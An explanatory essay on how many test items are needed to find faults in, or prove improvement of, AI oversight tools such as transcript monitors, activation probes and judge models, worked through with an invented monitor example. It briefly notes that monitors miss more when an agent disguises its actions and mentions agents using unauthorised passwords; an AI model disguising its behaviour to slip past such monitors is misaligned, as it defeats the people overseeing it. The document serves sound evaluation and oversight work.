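# Small diagnostic evaluation sets and powered held-out tests: what each can show about AI oversight tools

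## Finding faults and proving improvement with an evaluation set

An evaluation set is a collection of test cases for measuring an AI system or a tool that supervises one. Developers run the system or tool on every case, grade each result and usually report the average. They use these sets to find faults, by reading the cases that went wrong and working out why. They also use them to compare versions, concluding from a higher score that the newer version will perform better in future. A few dozen cases are often enough to find faults but rarely enough to show that one version is better than another. They are even weaker evidence of improvement when the developers used the same cases to build or choose the winning version.

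This matters especially for oversight tools (the monitors, classifiers and automated graders that people use to check what an AI system is doing). If a team wrongly believes its monitor has improved, it may trust the system being monitored more than it should.

### What a score estimates

An evaluation item is one scored test case, such as an exam question, a programming task, or a transcript (the record of what an AI system wrote and did during a piece of work) that a monitor has to classify. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls this a "test item". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, written for engineers, calls it a "task". Both call a single attempt at an item a "trial", a separate term that is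 needed because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. A piece of code, a person or another model then grades the attempt. In the simplest case, each item earns one or zero, and the set's score is the share of items the system got right.

That share describes only those particular items, and people usually want to know how a tool will perform on new ones. A company that tests a monitor on old transcripts already knows which of them contain misbehaviour. It wants to know how well the monitor will detect misbehaviour in the transcripts its agents produce next month. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare a benchmark to an intelligence test, in which the examiner uses someone's answer to a specific number sequence as evidence of a more general ability.

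Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this more exact by treating the questions in a set as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score estimates the system's average over that population. The estimate can be off because the questions drawn were unusually easy or hard, or because the system happened to answer them unusually well or badly. Asking each question several times reduces the error from chance variation in the answers, but only adding more questions reduces the error from the draw.

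*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has more uncertainty because it includes the chance involved in which questions ended up in the set. Using a set of hard science questions, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on those questions, but there are no good grounds for expecting it to do better on the next batch.

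Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough for a score to represent the population. The items must be independent of the system under test, so the system must not, for example, have been trained on them. The items must also be drawn independently from the same population, and there must be enough of them. The conditions are a matter of degree. Some dependence between the items and the system need not ruin the estimate, but it may considerably increase the margin of error and therefore the number of items needed for a reliable conclusion.

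### How it fails, and whether the new version is better

Evaluators learn how a system fails mainly by reading individual cases. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected value began 96.124991, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model in a less restrictive software harness, the score was 95%. Adding a thousand similar items would have made the original estimate more precise without correcting it. NAAIMES likewise tells evaluators to read transcripts of failed and odd runs, since an average can hide a misread instruction, a formatting error or a subtle refusal.

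Sets for this purpose can be small. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, partly because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples. For a mature agent, it advises larger and harder sets because the effects still to be found are smaller. Thirty tasks are enough to detect a revision that takes an agent from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything, but most revisions to a working tool have much smaller effects.

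Showing that a new version is better on fresh cases requires different evidence. From here on, a claim of improvement means a claim that one version would outperform another on fresh items from a named population. It is a prediction about items that nobody has scored yet. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, offers a useful way to think about this: if someone wrote a new set of questions with the same spread of difficulty, the original conclusion should generally hold. The claim must name the population because a monitor that has improved on transcripts of coding agents may not have improved on transcripts of customer-service bots.

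Two things can go wrong even when every item is labeled correctly. The set may have too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real difference of the size that matters. And if the developers tried several versions and kept the one with the highest score, that score will tend to overstate how good it is. This is called the winner's curse.

If an evaluation set consists entirely of the current version's past failures, that version's recorded score is zero, so almost any change will look like progress, including one that breaks other things. Even rerunning the unchanged version might raise the score, since some of the failures were bad luck. Anthropic describes a related problem in web search, where a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a monitor that flags every transcript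 gets full marks on a set that contains only misbehaviour.

### Diagnostic, development and held-out items

A diagnostic set contains items that developers examine to find and understand failures. A development set contains items they use for tuning and for making choices, such as which prompt to keep or at what threshold a monitor should raise an alarm. The same items are often used for both purposes, with little harm. A held-out set contains only items that were not used to build, tune or choose whatever is being tested.

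NAAIMES recommends that evaluators set aside two to five items for manual exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for a final evaluation that they run once, after tuning is over. The sets should share no items, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The guide lists tuning on the data used for the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

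The separation is sound advice, but the percentages suit small sets badly. Of 60 items, they would leave between 12 and 18 for the final test, which is a weak basis for any comparison. The guide calls the figures a rule of thumb and says that absolute size is typically what matters for the exploratory and tuning sets. The same surely applies to the evaluation set. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a paper on models that write code for drawing figures, keeps most of its data for the final test. It uses 150 items to choose among saved versions of the model and study its behaviour, and 945 for a final evaluation that begins only after everything else is fixed.

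Whether an item is held-out depends on its history, and in particular on whether anything people learned from it has influenced the tool. If a developer opens a held-out transcript that the monitor got wrong, sees why, and adds a line to the prompt, that transcript becomes a diagnostic item for the new prompt and every later prompt derived from it. It may still be a fair held-out test of an older version that the developer froze before opening it.

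Looking at a held-out score does less damage than acting on it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) checks held-out performance after each planned revision of a codebook, the written instructions a language model follows to label documents. These checks never change which revisions come next, their order or their wording, and the paper calls held-out performance "evaluative rather than diagnostic". This works as long as people keep to the plan. A rule against looking at the scores is cruder, but it doesn't rely on people to avoid acting on what they have seen.

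Diagnostic work during development can also affect results on items that nobody has opened. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) studies AI agents that check whether web pages are usable by people with disabilities, using an evaluation set of 250 items from 24 pages. Diagnostic work touched only 27 items, but they came from 19 of the pages, and a fix for one item can help with others from the same page. The paper therefore doesn't count the other 223 items as fresh. Leaving out every page that the diagnostic work touched cuts the set to 55 items on five pages. Inspecting about a tenth of the items thus compromised more than three quarters of them, and the paper doesn't treat even results on the remaining 55 as proof of generalization.

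Developers sometimes cannot get a held-out set. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a phone-based system that reads handwritten prescriptions. Its developers could not obtain fresh handwriting from a second writer. They had designed several fixes after inspecting failures, then measured them on the same images. The paper therefore labels these results in-sample, meaning that they come from the data that shaped the fixes, and does not present any number as a held-out result. The developers still put one of the resulting pipelines into production, partly on this evidence. That can be reasonable when nothing better is available, and the label lets readers see what kind of evidence supported the decision.

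Newly discovered failures can also become items in routine tests. At OpenAI, auditor agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. When they expose a gap in the existing tests, the company builds a fixed evaluation from what they found and uses it to compare models. A rising score on such a set is good evidence that newer models avoid the failures auditors have already found. It is less clear what the score implies about other failures, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem.

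### Oversight tools and the cost of a false improvement

Here, an oversight tool is anything people use to check or supervise an AI system. That includes methods for training a model on supervision weaker than the model, but three kinds come up most often.

A monitor watches what an AI system does and flags problems. A simple example is a program that scans a coding agent's log and raises an alert when the agent uses a password nobody gave it.

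An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. For example, a probe can be trained on the activations that accompany harmful and harmless answers, then used to score new answers as the model produces them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses probes this way and averages their output over a stretch of text, so that a single outlying score doesn't get a whole answer flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain and where, and only later turned them into active safety monitors. Showing that a probe separates two kinds of text in a laboratory sample is enough for the research use, but anyone who wants to deploy the probe needs to know how often it will miss.

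A judge model is a language model that grades the output of another system, for example by checking an answer against a written list of honesty criteria. Judge models make mistakes, so NAAIMES tells evaluators to validate the judges' verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample.

The categories overlap, since a monitor can be built from a probe or a judge model, and companies combine them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system from October 2026 in which probes screen activity first, a model then reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. For some of OpenAI's most sensitive activity, the system skips the first screening and goes straight to the model's review.

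Safety decisions depend on how well these tools work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned. It also says that a model needs a safety review of its combined protections before it moves to the next stage. If reviewers wrongly believe that a monitor catches more than it used to, they may approve access that they would otherwise have refused, or retire an older check that was still useful.

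The mistake is also hard to notice afterwards. Users complain when a product gets worse, but there is usually no signal when a monitor misses something, so a miss looks the same as good behaviour. OpenAI's system partly addresses this by sending a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screening for further review, according to NDTV Profit. Excessive caution also does harm, because a team that rejects a real improvement keeps a monitor that misses more, though the team still knows roughly how well that monitor works.

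### A running example

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse its numbers. A team has a monitor, a language model with a written prompt, that reads transcripts of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent did something forbidden. The team knows the right answer for 60 transcripts. Version 1 of the monitor judges 45 of them (75%) correctly.

The team writes eight revised prompts and tests each on the same 60 transcripts. The best one judges 51 correctly, or 85%. It correctly judges nine transcripts that version 1 got wrong, but misjudges three that version 1 got right. Of the other 48, 42 were right under both prompts and six were wrong under both.

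These results are useful for finding faults. The team can read the three losses to see what the new wording broke, and the six cases both prompts got wrong to see what neither can handle. The results are weaker evidence for the ten-percentage-point improvement the team would also like to announce. The new prompt may well be better than version 1, but it may also be about as good or slightly worse, and have scored highest because the team tried eight prompts and this one happened to suit these 60 transcripts.

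## What a small set can establish

In the running example, both prompts get six of the 60 transcripts wrong. Once the team has confirmed its labels for those six, it can conclude without statistics that the monitor can fail on transcripts like these, because one verified failure is enough to show that in a set of any size.

Verification matters because some apparent failures are grading errors, as the CORE-Bench episode showed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a verified failure provides. Suppose a testing procedure has a 2% chance of reporting a certain harmful output from a model that cannot produce it. A reproduced finding then makes the odds that the model can produce the output 50 times as high (one divided by 0.02). A clean run barely changes those odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually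 give a clean run too.

### How likely a failure is to turn up

Suppose a monitor fails on a share p of all transcripts, and the team draws n transcripts independently at random. The chance that none of them shows the failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the monitor fails on 5% of transcripts, a set of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

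| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 20 items | In 60 items | In 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

A few dozen random items will probably reveal any one common failure, but they are less likely to reveal all the common failures. If a monitor has five separate weaknesses, each affecting a different 5% of transcripts, the chance that 60 items include an example of every weakness is about 79%. Rare failures are hard to find even with much larger sets. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials 59% of the time.

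These figures assume that the items are independent. Ten transcripts from the same software project tend to go right or wrong together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Under a standard correction that Kaur uses, 60 transcripts in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry roughly as much information as 32 independent ones.

Reading a case can also show why the monitor failed. Suppose the team opens one of the three transcripts that the monitor misclassifies only with the new prompt. The agent used a password that the user had given it, and the monitor raised an alarm, apparently because a new sentence in the prompt describes password use as suspicious. The team can run the monitor on that transcript ten times with the sentence and ten times without it. If the false alarm appears every time with the sentence and never without it, the team has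 good evidence that the sentence caused this error. One transcript is enough to show this because the experiment varies the prompt and keeps the transcript fixed. To learn how many other transcripts the sentence affects, the team would need a sample.

### When no failures turn up

Suppose a monitor judges all 60 transcripts correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero, and the detection formula shows how high it could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in 60 transcripts is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% upper bound, because with any higher error rate, a result with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

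Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and for 60 items it gives 5%.

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

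Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the exact formula to plan sample sizes. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's error rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 items with no errors. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995, also with no errors. A single error raises the bound, so a team that expects a few needs more items.

A small test set that turns up no errors may still be enough if the tolerated error rate is high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, tests how often its procedure accepts a component that it should reject. It found no such errors in 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate. The check passed because this was below the 20% limit fixed beforehand. The paper adds that the result does not guarantee performance on kinds of component outside the test.

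The n in these formulas counts only the items on which the error could have occurred. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes this point about recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds. If only 30 of the 60 transcripts contain misbehaviour and the monitor catches all 30, the upper bound on the share of misbehaviour it misses is 9.5%. The labels must also be right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

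Treating an upper bound as a best guess can overstate how common something is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberately cautious figures can lead to poor decisions later. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with prior knowledge. That seems right for a monitor with a long record on similar transcripts. For a new kind of monitor, there is little prior knowledge to use, and the upper bound at least doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

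Another way to judge a clean set is by how well it separates two possible error rates. By a formula in Kaur, 60 clean items are almost five times as likely if the true error rate is 2.5% as if it is 5%, but only about 1.35 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. The set is therefore fairly good evidence against a common failure but provides almost no evidence against a rare one.

### Error bars on small sets

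Most scores fall between no errors and all errors, and evaluators usually put a 95% confidence interval around them. The coverage of a method for computing such intervals is the percentage of its intervals that contain the true value over many repeated samples, and a sound method has coverage of about 95%.

The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. For a score p̂ on n items, the 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Anthropic recommends standard errors of this kind for model evaluations. The best new prompt scored 51 out of 60, which gives an interval of 76% to 94%.

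The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. At 58 out of 60, the interval runs from 92% to 101%. At 60 out of 60, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has no width, which makes it look certain that the monitor is perfect. This happens because the formula estimates the spread from the observed score, so a lucky run that raises a high score also narrows the interval around it.

The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. At 60 out of 60, the lower limit is n/(n + 1.96²), or 94%. At 51 out of 60, the Wilson interval is 74% to 92%, only about two points lower than the textbook one.

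Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods of computing confidence intervals on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, also fell short of 95%.

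They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 60 correct out of 60, it gives an interval from 94.1% to just under 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

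The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method because it drew true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues instead drew accuracies that clustered in a narrow range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, though this problem soon disappeared with more data. The Wilson interval assumes nothing about which accuracies are likely, so its good results are more impressive.

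Separate simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) support the same choice. One group used artificial data, with many true pass rates close to 0 or 1. Another drew small random samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the true value.

| Items | Textbook interval, artificial data | Textbook interval, real benchmarks | Wilson interval, real benchmarks |
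|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 96% |

In the worst artificial case, the textbook interval contained the truth 17% of the time, compared with 91% for the Wilson interval's worst case.

In the real-benchmark column, the textbook method has almost exactly the right coverage at 100 items, which gives it some support. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the method usually works when its assumptions hold, and that no fixed sample size exists below which it always fails. But they argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large sets, so nobody has to judge whether a set is large enough. Miller favours the textbook method partly because it extends to questions that come in related groups. In the simulations of grouped questions, however, that extension's coverage was also too low on small sets, and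 only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. Anglin describes a correction that keeps the familiar formula but adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating.

The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters a great deal when a score is close to 100%, as a good monitor's should be, but hardly matters for a middling score such as 51 out of 60. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for computer-using agents, even when each one attempts a task only three times. Three successes in three attempts then give an interval of 44% to 100%, which is wide because three attempts reveal little. If the team picked the best of eight prompts, no interval of this kind corrects for that selection.

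### Hand-picked and deliberately hard items

All these bounds and intervals assume that the items are a random sample from the population of interest. If the team's 60 transcripts are ones that colleagues remembered as interesting, a perfect score puts no upper limit on the error rate in use. Suppose the monitor fails on every transcript in Portuguese, and nobody picked one. It scores 60 out of 60, but if half of next month's transcripts are in Portuguese, it will get at least half of them wrong. Kaur makes the general argument that, without some assumption linking the test items to real use, a clean test result implies nothing about the error rate in use.

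Repeating one hand-made case doesn't show how a model would behave in other cases. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) studies when language models step in to protect someone, using a single written scenario with 30 results for each combination of model and setting. In several combinations, the model showed a given behaviour all 30 times, which gives a Wilson interval of 89% to 100%. According to the paper, these intervals describe chance variation within that scenario and support no conclusion about other scenarios.

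Hand-picked items are often better than random ones for finding faults. Suppose a monitor fails on one transcript in 1,000 overall, but on one in five where the agent disguises what it is doing. Sixty random transcripts have a 6% chance of including a failure, while ten transcripts with disguised behavior have an 89% chance. Hard items are worth choosing when failures are rare in ordinary use and the team has some idea where to look, or when the people or systems under supervision may look for weaknesses themselves. Random items are still useful for finding failures that nobody thought to look for.

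A skilled search that finds nothing can also be evidence of safety. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave) that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the campaign would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable model, those odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain because measuring the 90% requires a model already known to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last reply.

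The average score on a set of hard items doesn't measure a tool's accuracy in real use, because it depends on how many hard items the team included. For example, a monitor that judges 95% of ordinary transcripts and 40% of disguised ones correctly would score about 68% on a set with 30 of each, but 49% on a set with 10 ordinary and 50 disguised transcripts. If one transcript in 100 is disguised in real use, its accuracy there is about 94%. The team could estimate the accuracy in real use by weighting the results for each kind of transcript by its real share, but only if it knows those shares and sampled randomly within each kind.

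Public sets of harmful prompts have a similar problem. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that their prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Attackers' prompts may look more like those in the sets, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

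## How many items a claim of improvement needs

In the running example, the best of the eight new prompts corrected nine of version 1's mistakes and made three new ones. Even if the team had written only that one prompt, this would be fairly weak evidence that it will do better on fresh transcripts. Confirming an improvement of a realistic size would take several hundred more transcripts.

### Significance and power

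To run a significance test, the team assumes that the two prompts are equally accurate and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one it saw. The test uses only the 12 transcripts on which the prompts disagree, because the other 48 don't help show which prompt is better. If the prompts are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss. There are 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, and 299 of them (7.3%) contain nine or more heads. A gap of nine to three in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the team doubles the 7.3% to get a p-value of about 0.15. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for two systems graded right or wrong on the same items.

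By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With 12 disagreements, the team would have needed ten gains and two losses. The p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the prompts were equally good, not the probability that they are.

The 0.05 threshold limits how often a test finds a difference that isn't there. Power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, grows with sample size. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one chat system to another. A survey of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 only about 30% of the time.

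The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises teams to determine before testing how large a difference would change a decision, then check whether the test could detect it. A team that sets the target afterwards can too easily choose whatever difference it found.

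### The paired formula

To calculate how many items a test needs, we give each transcript a difference score of +1 if only the new prompt is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is the gain in accuracy, δ. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Each square is 1 if exactly one prompt is right and 0 otherwise, so the average of the squares is the share of items on which exactly one prompt is right, called the disagreement rate, d. The variance is therefore d − δ², which in the running example is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19.

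The standard error of the average is the square root of the variance divided by n, here about 5.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain therefore runs from about −1 to +21 points.

For a result to be significant, the observed gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gains scatter around the true gain in roughly a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So for 80% of tests to clear the threshold, the true gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing this as δ = 2.80 × √(variance/n) and solving for n gives:

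n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / δ²

The squared term is about 7.85. If the disagreement rate stays at 20%, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.05², or about 620 transcripts.

| True gain | Items needed at 10% disagreement | At 20% disagreement | At 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
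| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |

Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed. For the team's 60 transcripts, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 15 points. This is optimistic, because the bell curve is a rough approximation for so few disagreements. Under the exact test, the chance of detecting a 15-point gain is closer to 70% than 80%.

Testing each version on a separate sample would take far more transcripts. The variances of the two scores then add up to 0.3475 for accuracies of 75% and 80%, so the team would need about 1,090 transcripts per version, or 2,180 in all. Pairing helps because the same transcripts tend to be easy or hard for both prompts, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, in 40 comparisons between language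 models, the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many items as the unpaired one.

The benefit of pairing disappears if the two versions don't face the same items. In one of Jarmak's designs, a review found that one of the two systems would have received a modified copy of the code under the same task name, so Jarmak treated the planned pairing as invalid.

A team that has not yet run both versions can estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot, or use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which draws on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For version 1 of the monitor, this gives 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, close to the 0.19 in the example.

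### Repeated answers

Some of the disagreement between two prompts is luck in individual answers. Miller's version of the formula separates this from lasting differences between items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the gap between models A and B, after averaging out the randomness in their answers. The σ² terms are the variances of single answers to a given question, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. Increasing K reduces the contribution of the σ² terms but does not change ω².

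In Miller's example, a benchmark has 198 questions, ω² is 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2% with one answer per question and 7.5% with ten. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6%. If the answers had no random variation, detecting a 3-point difference with the same ω² would take 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

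The value of 1/9 seems to be a slip. Miller derives it by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12. With 1/12, the percentages would be 12.9% and 6.8% and the number of questions would be about 730 instead of 969, but the point about repetition still holds.

The benefit of repeated runs depends on the tool. An activation probe normally gives the same score every time it is run on the same stored activations, so rerunning it adds nothing. But a monitor that writes out its reasoning can give very different scores for the same transcript. If half the variance in the running example came from this variation between runs, ten runs per prompt on each transcript would cut the requirement for a 5-point gain from 620 transcripts to about 340. The number of monitor runs would rise from 1,240 to 6,800, but that may be worthwhile if running the monitor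 is cheap and labelling a transcript takes an expert an hour.

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Miller advises against lowering it as a substitute for repeating questions, because that changes the system under test and can turn variation between answers, which repetition would average out, into variation between questions, which would remain.

### Items that come in groups

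This formula also assumes that items are independent. If they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the team has to replace the variances with versions that also account for the correlation between scores within a group. Miller found that this correction made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

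The simpler correction that Kaur uses multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average group size and r is the correlation within groups. When two versions are compared, r must be the within-group correlation of the differences between their scores on each item, since both versions may score poorly on a whole group without differing on it. With groups of ten and an r of 0.1, the required number rises from 620 transcripts to about 1,180.

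Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same group matters when the groups are large. Kotawala examined the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a public exam-style benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. Treating the subjects as groups raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects.

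Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. Predicting performance in other subjects requires treating the 14 subjects as a random sample of all subjects, and 14 is a small sample. This isn't necessary for predicting which model would do better on new questions in the same 14 subjects. Similarly, a team whose monitor will face new software projects should count projects as well as transcripts.

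### What goes wrong in a small test

Suppose the new prompt is really 5 points better. With 60 transcripts, the team has only about a 14% chance of a significant result. If it gets one, the estimate will be too high, because a gain must be at least about 11 points to reach significance. On average, the significant estimates would be about 14 points, nearly three times the true gain.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. At 80% power it is only 1.12, so the significant gains reported by a team with 620 transcripts would average 5.6 points. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results also start to have the wrong sign fairly often.

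Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which concluded that attractive parents have more daughters. The reported difference was 8 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. They calculate that even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Nearly 3,000 people were too few because the plausible effect was so small.

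Lakens (2025) objects to these measures in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* and says researchers would do better to learn the smallest observed effect that could reach significance, which is 11 points in the running example. Gelman replied that he still recommends the measures and thinks researchers should analyse a study's design before collecting data. They disagree about how to teach and measure the exaggeration, but both accept that selecting significant results causes it.

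A non-significant result is also easy to misread. Suppose the team tests a cheaper monitor, hoping it is no worse, and finds six gains and six losses. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from −11 to +11 points. If the cheaper monitor were really 10 points worse, a test of this size would fail to detect the drop more than half the time.

To support a claim that nothing important got worse, the team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If the limit is 5 points, the monitors disagree on 20% of transcripts and they really are equally accurate, about 630 transcripts give an 80% chance of passing.

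The team should also check false alarms and missed misbehaviour separately. A prompt that prevents ten false alarms but misses four more cases of misbehaviour is more accurate, but may be a worse monitor. Suppose 30 of the 60 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the new prompt catches nothing that version 1 missed and newly misses a fifth of all misbehaviour. The exact test would need at least six new misses to detect this decline, which would happen only 57% of the time.

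### Benchmarks too small for their rankings

In 2020, Card and colleagues applied this reasoning to GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated how often a new model would agree with the best existing one, calculated the minimum detectable effect for each test, and compared it with the gains that papers had claimed. On MRPC, with 1,725 items, a model needed a gain of about 1.6 points for 80% power, but the average claimed gain was 0.6. The average claimed gain was also below the detectable gain on the other two of the three smallest tests, but not on most of the larger ones. On RTE, with 3,000 items, the detectable gain was 1.2 points and the average claimed gain was 3.9. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test.

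Gains are harder to detect when scores are already high. Bowman and Dahl (2021) write in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% needs about 100 times as many. That multiple is probably too high for a paired test. Two models that are each right 98% of the time can disagree on at most about 4% of items, and if disagreements become ten times rarer along with errors, the test needs about ten times as many items. Even so, a developer of an accurate monitor would need tens of thousands of items to confirm such a gain.

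Kotawala applies the analysis to more recent rankings. The resolution ratio is the number of items in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if its ratio is below 1. In the running example, the best new prompt has a ratio of 0.4, because the team has 60 transcripts and would need about 150 to detect a 10-point gap.

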